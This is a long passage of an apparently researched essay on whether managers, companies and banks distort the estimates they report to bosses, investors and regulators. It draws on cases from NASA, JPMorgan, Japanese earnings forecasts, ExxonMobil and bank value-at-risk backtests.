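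Most of the evidence comes from software projects. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) examined the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that they wrote biased status reports 60% of the time. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, which Keil co-wrote, the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. So more than 40% of all reports made the project look better than it was, and fewer than 20% made it look worse. A pessimistic report presumably helps a manager who wants more staff or a later deadline.

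Employees who misreport a project's status don't always intend to deceive anyone for long. In one of the studies the article describes, employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was still time to fix it. Someone who expects to catch up by March can call a project "on schedule" in January and half believe it. The same researchers found that pessimists gave the most accurate reports, because their pessimism offset mistakes in their assessment of the project. This suggests that some of the optimism in status reports is honest error.

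Much of the remaining distortion comes from fear of the person receiving the report. In one survey, project managers said that an executive's power over their careers strongly affected whether they slanted reports optimistically. Managers in another study were less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior executive had championed, and one interviewee said that telling the executive to cancel it would be "career suicide". Another said he wrote many reports about a project's problems until his employers let him go. Appointing a powerful sponsor, a standard recommendation for large projects, may therefore make status reports less truthful. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 people working on government computer systems, found that slanting was more likely on large and important projects with weak controls, which are the projects a board most needs to hear about.

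Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking people about their own reporting. They may admit to less distortion than they commit, or describe an honest misjudgement as a tactful choice. But someone who says he slanted a report reveals something about his private estimate, which can't be learned from sales records.

Senior people can also receive an accurate warning and not pass it on or act on it. HealthCare.gov, the $630 million website for uninsured Americans to buy health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked. An outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about its report in April. Some members of Congress said that they were still hearing in September that the project was on track, and accused the government and its contractors of withholding information. That would be distortion if whoever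 reassured Congress believed the warning, but they may not have seen it, or may have thought that the contractors had since dealt with the problems. The MIT Sloan Management Review article also describes three failed Canadian computing projects in which staff told powerful managers about serious problems and the managers carried on anyway.

### The odds of losing a space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. He reported their answers in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000.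 Feynman pointed out that at management's odds, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The engineers' estimate of about 1 loss in 100 flights implied a chance of about 22% of at least one loss by then, while management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied a chance of 1 in 4,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was, if anything, slightly optimistic.

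Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Management's figure was more than 300 times lower than the Marshall engineers', who reported to it. But the engineers disagreed with one another by a factor of 100 or more, so honest people could evidently reach very different answers. The manufacturer had a commercial reason to favour a low figure, and the independent adviser gave the highest one.

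Gradual shading on the way up can hardly explain the gap between 1 in 100 and management's 1 in 100,000, since ten managers in a row would each have had to halve the estimate. Management seems to have reached its number differently. The range safety officer, who protected the public from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or roughly 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that a vehicle carrying people was far more reliable, with a chance of success "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

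He offered two explanations for management's confidence and did not choose between them. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep the government's money coming, which would be distortion. Or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they and their engineers hardly talked to each other. The commission found evidence of poor communication in the launch decision itself. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and the people who made the final decision to launch never heard about the recommendation.

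### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012, JPMorgan's reported risk fell because the bank changed how it calculated risk. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had taken enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on them. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed these events from emails and interviews in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

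In January 2012 the office's trading helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days. The bank temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month it gave the office a new value-at-risk model, which cut the office's reported risk by about half and ended the breach. The traders didn't have to sell anything and went on to add to their positions. In April the bank told investors that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning the new model. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

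The people involved knew in advance that the new model would lower the office's value at risk. An internal email about raising the limit predicted a 44% reduction. An analyst who worked for the office had built the model, and the bank's own inquiry later found some evidence that the model review group had rushed its work under pressure from the office. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were.

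This evidence doesn't establish that anyone believed the higher figure. Work on the new model had begun in 2011, before the breach, and people in the office thought that the old model exaggerated their risk. The spreadsheet error was an honest mistake, even though it was convenient. But the office had much less reason to look for mistakes in the new model once it brought reported risk back under the limit. The emails show that staff wanted a lower number and pressed for the model that supplied one, but not what risk they would have reported if there had been no limit to meet.

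The subcommittee could judge intent better than almost any outside reader because it could compel the bank to hand over its emails. It also found that early in 2012 another of the bank's measures had projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". He may have believed this, because the projection had jumped suddenly and looked like a calculation error. Anyone who relied only on the new value at risk would not have known about this other estimate.

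Evidence about what boards themselves hear is even scarcer. Boards seldom complain in public that a manager has been less than candid, as OpenAI's board did about its chief executive in 2023. In JPMorgan's case the complaint came from a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which found in 2013 that senior managers had learned of serious problems in how the office valued its positions and had failed to tell the board's audit committee promptly.

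## Do companies distort the forecasts they give investors and the public?

A chief executive can gain from earnings guidance that is too high, which supports the share price now, or too low, which is easier to beat later. So studies have disagreed about whether guidance tends to be too high or too low. Most had only the forecasts and outcomes, without the private estimates behind the forecasts. A Japanese dataset comes close to providing those estimates.

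### Two forecasts of the same profit

Japanese stock exchanges require listed companies to publish forecasts of their annual sales and profits. The Ministry of Finance and the Cabinet Office also ask companies for forecasts of the same two figures in a confidential quarterly survey about the state of the economy. In *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?*, Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan (2020) matched the two sets of forecasts for about 1,800 listed companies a year, from the mid-2000s to 2017.

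If a company answers the ministry honestly, its survey answer is the private estimate *m* and its public forecast is the report *r*. Comparing the two within the same company and year also removes the effect of sincere optimism, because an overoptimistic manager should overestimate both by the same amount. Any remaining gap comes from the difference in audience.

Public profit forecasts were lower than survey answers by 0.10% of sales, and public sales forecasts were lower by 0.47%. For a company with the sample's median sales of 35 billion yen, the profit gap is about 36 million yen, or 2.5% of the median profit. The gaps are small compared with the usual forecasting error, at roughly 4–7% of the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) for profit errors and 5–9% for sales errors. The paper's introduction gives much higher figures, about 10% of the range for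 profits and the whole range for sales, but its tables don't support them.

Both kinds of profit forecast were too high on average, the survey answers more so:

| When the company made the forecast (averages, % of sales) | Outcome minus public forecast, *x* − *r* | Outcome minus survey answer, *x* − *m* | Survey answer minus public forecast, *m* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or more before the year's end | −0.31 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
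| Less than six months before | −0.04 | −0.26 | 0.22 |

The public forecasts from the second half of the year had an average error close to zero, but on these figures the companies were neither candid nor well informed. On average, they overestimated their profit by 0.26% of sales and gave investors forecasts that were 0.22% of sales lower than their own expectations. The shading happened to offset most of the optimism, so the public forecasts were more accurate on average than the companies' survey answers.

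The averages in the table don't adjust for which companies forecast at which times. When Charoenwong and colleagues compared forecasts within the same company and year, the gap was 0.17% of sales in the last six months and too small to distinguish from zero in each of the two earlier periods. However, companies were slightly more likely to beat their public forecasts than their survey answers at every stage of the year. Most of the shading seems to happen shortly before the results, when a lower forecast is most useful to a manager who wants to beat it.

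Managers can also change the outcome they forecast, whereas the outcome in the bridge example at the start didn't depend on the report. Unusually many companies reported profits just above their public forecast, but profits didn't cluster around the survey answers. Companies that had been more pessimistic in public than in the survey tended to invest less than they had planned, and their accounts showed more signs of managed earnings. Managers seem to forecast low profits in public and then raise profits to just above the forecast, which would make those forecasts look more accurate than they otherwise would.

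### Are the survey answers candid?

Companies have little to fear from answering the ministry honestly. The law forbids the government from penalising a company for its answers, and the ministry keeps them on a computer with no network connection. Nearly 90% of large companies reply. Companies that forecast higher profits in the survey later invested more.

A company that worries about tax or hopes for government help might understate its profits in its survey answers to the ministry. Those answers were still higher than the public forecasts, so if some companies did understate them, the real gap between what companies believed and what they forecast publicly is wider than the measured one.

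Carelessness in the survey answers is harder to rule out. They missed actual profits by more than the public forecasts did (2.5% of sales versus 2.2% at the longer horizon). Someone in the finance department may simply copy the internal budget onto the survey form. If the budget contains targets that nobody expects to meet, the survey answer will exceed the company's private estimate, and an honest public forecast will look pessimistic by comparison.

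The survey answer and the public forecast may also date from different weeks. Companies must revise a public forecast after a large change in their prospects, but not after a small one. Charoenwong and colleagues found that companies revised their survey answers more often than their public forecasts, and that the gap persisted after the researchers removed stale forecasts. Old survey data is therefore an unlikely explanation, though we still don't know who filled in the forms.

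The paper also seems to have remained a working paper. EconPapers' *Details about Ben Charoenwong*, a publication list updated in October 2025, includes no journal version. The direction of the gap is safer to rely on than its size, because the introduction and the tables give different figures for the size.

### What makes the gap wider, narrower or negative

The best reason to read the gap as distortion is that it varies with what managers stand to gain. The gap was wider at companies that pay large bonuses, where clerks have no reason to make more copying errors. The estimates imply a gap of 0.09% of sales where senior officers receive no bonus, and 0.19% where bonuses make up a quarter of their pay. However, the evidence for a link with senior officers' bonuses is statistically weak. The link was clearer for bonuses across the whole workforce, most of whom have no say in the company's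 guidance.

Pay data are consistent with the same explanation. Officers earned more the year after their company had been pessimistic in public, mainly through larger bonuses, and ordinary employees' pay rose much less.

Pressure from investors had a similar effect. Companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds and asset managers, published more pessimistic forecasts relative to their survey answers. Since these funds may prefer cautious companies, Charoenwong and colleagues also looked at what happened when the funds were distracted. Suppose a fund owns shares in a Japanese machine maker and in Brazilian mines, and mining shares collapse. The fund's managers will probably give the machine maker less attention for a while, even though the collapse has little to do with its prospects. Forecasts were less pessimistic relative to survey answers at companies whose foreign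 investors were distracted in this way, and at companies whose investors had held the shares for several years. Attention from institutional investors therefore seems to have made forecasts less candid, even though these investors usually have a reputation for disciplining managers.

The shading reversed when companies needed money. Those that named financing as their main business concern in the survey published profit forecasts that exceeded their survey answers by about 0.6% of sales. That estimate is imprecise, but the reversal was strongest among companies that relied on selling shares, which gain most from a high share price. Companies that were pessimistic in public were also less likely to issue new shares that year.

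Investors did not correct for the shading. After a pessimistic public forecast, companies were more likely to beat analysts' expectations, and their shares rose when the results came out and didn't fall back over the next two months. Unlike the investors in Stein's model, these investors could not work out the right correction, because they couldn't see the survey answers and the direction of the bias changed with a company's finances. Companies also tended to shade less in the year after a pessimistic forecast, so even an investor who kept records might have struggled to find a pattern.

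### Reading motives from the errors

In most countries, researchers have no second forecast to compare with the public one, so they ask whether forecast errors follow managers' incentives. Rogers and Stocken did this in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005), using guidance from about 600 American companies between 1996 and 2000. According to Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed Stocken about the study, managers of financially distressed companies tended to forecast higher earnings than analysts expected. Stocken said this was because a manager who predicts more bad results is likely to lose his job. Companies in profitable industries with few competitors tended to forecast lower earnings than analysts did, which could discourage others from entering the market.

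Managers were also more likely to slant a forecast when they were less likely to be found out. Honest error alone does not easily explain this. Companies whose earnings are hard to predict will make larger mistakes, but honest mistakes should include forecasts that are too high and too low, not mainly ones that suit the manager.

Investors in the study discounted forecasts that were higher than analysts' but at first believed low ones, even though the low ones were just as likely to be biased. A low forecast can protect a manager's bonus or keep out a competitor, even though it seems to go against his interest, as the division head's modest requests did. Readers who trust every unflattering number can therefore be misled by the kind of shading found in Japan.

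In more recent years, American companies have issued nearly 90% of their earnings forecasts together with, or just after, their latest results. *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias* (Baginski, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) covers 29,559 such forecasts by 1,927 companies between 2001 and 2019. The forecasts tended to be too high when the latest results had fallen short of analysts' expectations, and too low when results had beaten expectations by more than two cents a share.

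Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share and it earns $1.80. If 60% of such a shortfall usually lasts into the next year, the best forecast for that year is $1.88. A manager who treats the shortfall as mostly temporary might forecast $1.95. If the company had earned $2.20 instead, the best forecast would be $2.12, and the same manager might forecast $2.05. In both cases he gives the latest result too little weight.

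A manager who forecasts too optimistically after a bad year and too pessimistically after a very good one could be making honest mistakes. The results surprised him too, and people with firm expectations are slow to abandon them. But both errors also benefit him. The optimistic forecast suggests that he is still a capable manager, and the pessimistic one may keep his next bonus target from rising too far. The same worry arose with the sales quotas, which rose more readily than they fell.

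Baginski and colleagues tried several ways to tell these explanations apart. The errors were larger when fewer analysts followed the company, when the risk of a lawsuit was lower, when the forecast covered a longer period, and when managers had more reason to worry about their careers. They were also larger than analysts' errors, although managers usually know more about their own companies. Analysts seem to have picked up most of their bias from managers, since their bias was over 90% smaller when managers gave no forecast with the results.

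That makes a purely honest explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Managers know more than analysts, but they are more attached to their own plans. When they issued an over-optimistic forecast after a bad result, they used more confident and upbeat language, which is consistent with either lying or sincere optimism. The researchers caution that a study of past records cannot establish intent.

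The American forecasts were most biased when made far in advance, while the Japanese gap was widest near the end of the year. These findings are compatible because the managers probably had different aims. A manager who promises a recovery is safest if nobody can check for a long time, whereas one who wants to beat a forecast can wait until he has a good idea of the result and then lower expectations to slightly below it.

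American investors missed the bias at first but corrected for it over the next 60 days, and sooner if the manager had a history of biased forecasts or the company had more sophisticated shareholders.

### Choosing how vague to be

Managers can also influence investors by widening a forecast's range without changing its midpoint. A manager who is fairly sure that earnings will be between $0.95 and $1.05 a share can publish a range of $0.70 to $1.30 instead. Both ranges have a midpoint of $1.00, and earnings will probably fall inside either. But investors who see the wider range will think the manager knows less than he does and react less strongly to the news.

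Cheng, Luo and Yue (2013) report in *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* that more than 80% of American companies' numerical forecasts are ranges or other inexact forms rather than single figures. They studied whether managers make forecasts more or less precise to suit their own share trades. A manager about to sell shares gains if good news has its full effect on the price and bad news is kept vague, while one about to buy would prefer the opposite.

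Research has found that managers' incentives affected the precision of their forecasts. The effect was stronger where investors had difficulty judging how much managers knew, and weaker at companies with many institutional shareholders. In Japan, such shareholders seemed to make public forecasts more pessimistic. Large investors may push managers to beat their forecasts while also making some distortions easier to detect, so there is no simple answer to whether closer scrutiny makes guidance more honest.

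Neither comparing forecasts with outcomes nor comparing midpoints would reveal this kind of distortion. To find it with paired forecasts, a researcher would have to ask managers privately for a range as well as a single figure.

### Companies still looking for money

Young companies that raise venture capital forecast several years ahead, often before they have much revenue. Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand studied such forecasts in *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* (2007) and found them too optimistic on average. The founders had the same incentive as the Japanese companies that were short of finance, and investors had to wait years to check the later figures.

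But many founders are probably sincere optimists, like the business owners Bloom and colleagues surveyed. A founder who doubted his five-year plan might never have started. Without a survey like the Japanese one, we can't tell how much of the excess the founders believed.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

A company can also have a forecast about the world that matters more to the public than the company's profits do. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected the projections that scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil recorded in internal documents and scientific journals between 1977 and 2003. On average, the scientists projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade. Between 63% and 83% of the projections agreed with the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison.

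The company's leaders sounded far less certain in public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or, more often, on speculation. He gave no figure of his own, so we can't calculate the difference between a reported forecast *r* and the scientists' estimate. But a reasonable listener would have concluded that nobody could say how much the world would warm, even though the company's own scientists had been recording projections for two decades.

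ExxonMobil replied that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company has also pointed to a 2019 judgment in which a New York court found that the state had failed to prove that ExxonMobil misled investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, not about its statements on climate science.

Other objections to treating the contrast as proof of distortion are stronger. Some of the projections came from outside researchers' models, which ExxonMobil's scientists had only reproduced. Others appeared in public journals, so the company did not keep all of its scientists' work secret. And Raymond may not have believed his scientists, just as NASA's managers may not have believed their engineers. If so, he reported his own opinion honestly, and the public was wrong to assume that it reflected the company's research.

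The accuracy of the projections, which attracted most of the attention, shows only that the scientists' honest error was small, so it doesn't settle this question. If the company's leaders believed their scientists, the doubts they expressed in public would have been just as misleading even if the warming had never come.

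## Do banks understate the risks they report to regulators?

Banks have an unusually direct reason to understate their risk, because regulators use the banks' own estimates to decide how much capital they must hold. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses, and banks find it expensive to raise. Estimates of trading risk are unusually easy to backtest, or check against actual results, because every trading day produces a result. Backtests suggest that large banks overstated their risk in calm years and that some probably understated it when they were short of capital during the 2007–2009 crisis.

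### What a low estimate saves

Under the rule that applied for most of the period researchers have studied, a bank multiplied its own value at risk by a number between 3 and 4 and had to hold that much capital against trading losses. The multiplier depended on how many exceptions the bank had had in the past 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set the schedule, and the committee has since halved the multipliers:

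| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 rule | Multiplier, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million. If it reports that figure and stays in the green zone, it must hold $300 million in capital under the 1996 rule. If it reports $70 million, it must hold only $210 million at first. Assuming that daily profits follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure about 13 times a year, so it will probably have five of these exceptions after about five months and ten after about nine. Its requirement rises to $238 million after five exceptions and $280 million after ten, which is still less than the $300 million it would hold if it reported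 honestly. A smaller understatement can lead to a higher requirement than a large one. A bank that reports $90 million and has five exceptions must hold $306 million.

The multiplier is this lenient because the committee designed it only to restore missing capital, without adding a fine. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the reported figure covers 98% of days instead of 99%. On a bell curve, the 99% figure is about 1.14 times the 98% figure, so correcting the shortfall raises the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4. The same reasoning gives a multiplier of about 4 for ten exceptions, and the schedule doesn't raise it further for any additional exceptions.

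Supervisors can do more than raise the multiplier. A bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound and may have to provide much more data. In the red zone, the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model and impose a standard formula, which can require far more capital. For a bank considering a large understatement, losing that permission is probably a more serious threat than a higher multiplier.

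The current standard, in force since January 2023, keeps the same ratio between the highest and lowest multipliers, so on the figures above the comparison becomes $140 million against $150 million. The new rules halve the penalties in absolute terms, which Sizova (2021) objects to in *Banks' Next Top Model*, but they also halve the basic multiplier, so the penalty is the same share of the requirement as before. The rules, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee), also now base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, although backtests still use value at risk.

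The Basel Committee has also added tests for individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the standard formula, and a desk that reported 70% of its true value at risk would have roughly an even chance of exceeding that limit. A desk can also lose permission to use its model if the daily profits the model implies differ too much from those the bank's own pricing systems produce.

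The question does not arise for many banks now, because they don't use their own models under the new rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). UBS and Bank of Montreal, for example, chose the standard formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The European Union granted its banks temporary relief from parts of the rules in June 2026, but *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that this has done little to encourage them to use internal models. Risk managers expect further reform to bring only a small increase in model use (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The evidence on misreporting therefore comes from the period under the older rule, when large banks relied on their own models.

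### When banks run short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected values at risk and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their 497 quarterly observations cover 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected over 63 trading days if the 1-in-100 values at risk were accurate. But the quarterly average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

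A burst of exceptions in a crisis isn't evidence of distortion, since the markets surprised nearly everyone. Begley and colleagues therefore asked whether exceptions rose most at banks that were short of equity, the shareholders' stake as a percentage of the bank's assets. If banks report honestly, equity shouldn't affect how often exceptions occur. A bank short of equity may take larger or smaller gambles, but an accurate value at risk would rise or fall with them, so losses would still exceed it on about 1 day in 100.

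When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the sample average. This estimate compares each bank with its own average and adjusts for whatever affected all the banks in the same quarter, so a permanently weak risk department or a general market shock can't explain it.

The researchers convert the result into an understatement of roughly 20%. They use a slightly higher estimate of 1.28 extra exceptions, which brings the quarterly total to 1.91, or 3% of trading days. If losses follow a bell curve, they exceed the reported risk figure that often when the figure is about four fifths of its true value. Understating risk by that much would cut a bank's capital requirement for trading by about a fifth. In 2008 that requirement averaged 4.1% of the banks' core capital, so the saving would have been a little under 1%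 of core capital at a typical bank. At Credit Suisse, where the requirement was 13.3%, it would have been nearly 3%.

The link with equity was also stronger where banks would have gained more from understating their risk. It was concentrated in banks whose trading risk was large relative to their equity, and it nearly doubled after a bank's share price fell by 5% or more in a quarter, when selling new shares is difficult.

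Another test used the jump in the multiplier at the fifth exception. A bank just below the jump has good reason to be cautious, because one more exception raises its multiplier by 0.40 and brings extra scrutiny. A bank past the jump is already under that scrutiny, and each further exception adds only about 0.10 or 0.15 to its multiplier. But the quality of its model shouldn't change suddenly at the same point. Begley and colleagues grouped banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters, reasoning that an honest bank can expect about one more in the next quarter. Banks with two or three exceptions averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while those with four to seven averaged 2.48.

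### Could bad models explain it?

A bank can have many exceptions simply because its model is bad. If some banks misjudged the risk of mortgage securities before the crisis, their losses would have reduced their equity while their outdated models kept producing exceptions. Comparing each bank with its own average doesn't remove this problem, because the bank's model fails in the same quarters that its equity is low.

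Begley and colleagues argue that large banks update their models often, so unintentional errors should not last long. The link with equity hardly changed when they excluded 2007, the year in which banks had had the least time to adjust their models. It also remained when they controlled for how closely each bank's share price followed the price of mortgage securities. Controlling for the previous quarter's exceptions, a rough measure of how inaccurate the model already was, weakened the link by about 25%.

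The comparison around the fifth exception is less convincing than the fivefold difference suggests. It rests on only 21 quarterly observations above the line and 46 below, and a bank with seven recent exceptions probably has a worse model than a bank with two. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the observations, the jump was no longer statistically significant. They still found a stronger link between low equity and exceptions among the banks above the line. That link did not appear when they moved the line to three, five or six exceptions as a check.

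The larger weakness is that the result depends on the crisis. When the researchers dropped the ten quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and again compared banks with their own averages, they found no detectable link between equity and exceptions. The link was strongest in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, when equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Banks had the most to gain from understating their risk then, but their models were also least reliable, so the timing fits both explanations.

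Sizova offers some evidence from a calmer period. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions, the opposite of what regulators intended. Deliberate understatement would produce this result, but so would honest mistakes in building new models.

Distortion probably helps explain the crisis results, because banks with little to save showed no link between equity and exceptions. But banks with large trading books were also more exposed to whatever the models missed, and we don't know what their risk managers privately believed. The 20% figure is therefore the whole shortfall associated with low equity, including any honest error.

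### Choosing a softer method

A bank that wants a lower risk figure can choose a method that gives one, as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did in 2012. Reported risk normally rises when markets become more volatile. Begley and colleagues found weak statistical evidence that it rose less at banks that were short of equity, which hints at the same practice.

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used disclosures from 2002 to 2019 to study how 17 large banks modelled risk. A bank could apply past market movements to its portfolio (historical simulation) or a large number of randomly generated ones (Monte Carlo simulation). It could also choose how much market data to use, with a minimum of one year. The rules based capital on a ten-day loss, which the bank could estimate directly or calculate by multiplying its one-day figure by the square root of 10, about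 3.16.

On the researchers' most cautious estimates, value at risk was 10% higher when banks used Monte Carlo simulation, 13% higher when they scaled up the one-day figure, and 50% higher when they used more than a year of data. The methods that gave lower figures did not lead to frequent exceptions outside periods of high volatility, so the multiplier gave banks little reason to avoid them.

Banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. They were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or extra data. They were also less likely to estimate the ten-day loss directly, which doesn't fit the pattern because that method gave the lower figure.

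The latest version of *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) reports that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk. Safer portfolios therefore can't explain their lower figures. An honest preference for simplicity could still explain their choice of method, since historical simulation is simpler and needs fewer assumptions, and many banks have moved to it. But that wouldn't explain why banks short of equity were more likely to prefer it.

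Banks could also make a model look better by changing the profits they compared it with. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk of $10 million and its positions lose $11 million in a day, but it earns $2 million in fees. If it counts the fees, its loss is $9 million and the day no longer counts as an exception. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees, commissions and the results of trading during the day, and that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models. The current Basel rules exclude fees and commissions from the comparison.

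### The same problem with loans

Banks also use their own models to set capital against loans, and honest errors in these estimates are much harder to detect. If a bank puts a borrower's chance of default in the next year at 1%, and the borrower repays, the regulator learns almost nothing about whether the right figure was 2%. It has to track defaults across many loans, often for years.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) found that German banks' internal models systematically underestimated the credit risk in their loan portfolios, according to Begley and colleagues' summary. That bias could come from optimism. Plosser and Santos (2018) came closer to identifying a motive by comparing how different banks rated the same loans. If two banks lend to the same company and one puts its chance of default at 1% and the other at 2%, the difference can't be due to the company.

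The banks might still honestly disagree about the risk, but according to Mariathasan and colleagues, Plosser and Santos found that highly leveraged banks, which have little equity for their size, tended to produce the estimates that reduced their capital requirements. Those estimates also contained little information about the prices of the loans. One possible reason is that the banks set interest rates using a different estimate of the risk from the one they gave regulators. If so, the interest rates partly reflect the banks' private estimates.

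A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, so a bank can improve its next result by changing either its loans or its model. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2020), cited by Mariathasan and colleagues, found that European banks changed their models between the official stress tests of 2014 and 2016 in ways that lowered their projected loan losses. In 2021 the European Central Bank concluded in a review that banks' modelling choices contributed to underestimates of the capital they needed.

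Regulators have responded by limiting how far a bank can lower its capital requirement with its own models. Under the final Basel III package, a bank's own risk figures for loans and trading cannot reduce the requirement below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give, so a bank already at that floor gains nothing by reporting less risk.

### Banks that overstated their risk

Before the crisis, researchers worried that banks overstated their risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. If the banks' value-at-risk figures had been accurate, losses should have exceeded them on about 74 of those days, but they did so on only two. The paper estimated that the banks overstated their value at risk by between 19% and 79%.

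Some of this overstatement was probably honest error. Pérignon and colleagues suggest that the banks were extremely cautious and that they underestimated how far losses in one business offset gains in another. Suppose two trading desks each have a value at risk of $10 million. If their results are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the bank's combined value at risk is about $14 million, because the desks rarely have large losses on the same day. A bank that adds the two figures reports $20 million and overstates its risk by 41%. Banks that counted fee income in their daily profits would also have had fewer exceptions, which could make their risk figures look more cautious than they were.

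Begley and colleagues suggest that banks were also trying to avoid the yellow zone. By the Basel Committee's figures, a bank with a perfectly accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. But the higher multiplier alone doesn't explain overstatement on this scale. A bank that reports $120 million instead of a true $100 million must hold $360 million, while a bank that reports the true figure and has five exceptions must hold only $340 million. Banks must therefore have put a high value on avoiding supervisors' attention, or overstated their risk by mistake.

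These findings are compatible with understatement in the crisis. Begley and colleagues also found caution in the calm years of 2002–2006, when the banks in their sample had only about a seventh of the expected exceptions. Their evidence of understatement comes from how a bank's exceptions changed when its equity fell. A bank with plenty of capital can report a high risk figure and still meet its capital minimum, so it gains little by lowering the figure. A bank close to the minimum may have to sell shares at a bad price unless it reports less risk.

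Both biases could also have arisen without any intent to mislead. A model that estimates risk from the past few years will overstate it when a calm period follows a volatile one, and understate it when a crisis begins. *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a student research paper by Chen and Zheng, reports 47 exceptions at Canada's five largest banks during the crisis years, against an expected 43, so their earlier overstatement of risk seems to have disappeared by then. Models that adjust slowly can explain why exceptions rose everywhere, but they less easily explain why exceptions rose most at banks that were short of equity.

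Because many banks started from an overstated figure, some could have reduced it for strategic reasons without it showing in their exceptions. A bank that usually reports $140 million when it believes the true figure is $100 million can report $105 million when capital is short. The new figure is more accurate, but a regulator who is used to the cushion will think the bank has reduced its risk by a quarter.

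## Are cost overruns on large projects the result of lying or of error?

A bank can check its risk estimate every trading day, but a city that builds a metro can check its cost estimate only once, often many years after approving the project. Data on finished projects show that most cost more than planned, and since the 1980s some researchers have argued that planners lie to get projects approved. Project-planning researchers call this strategic misrepresentation.

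The best-known evidence comes from 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared each project's inflation-adjusted construction cost with the estimate decision-makers had when they approved the project. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
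|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
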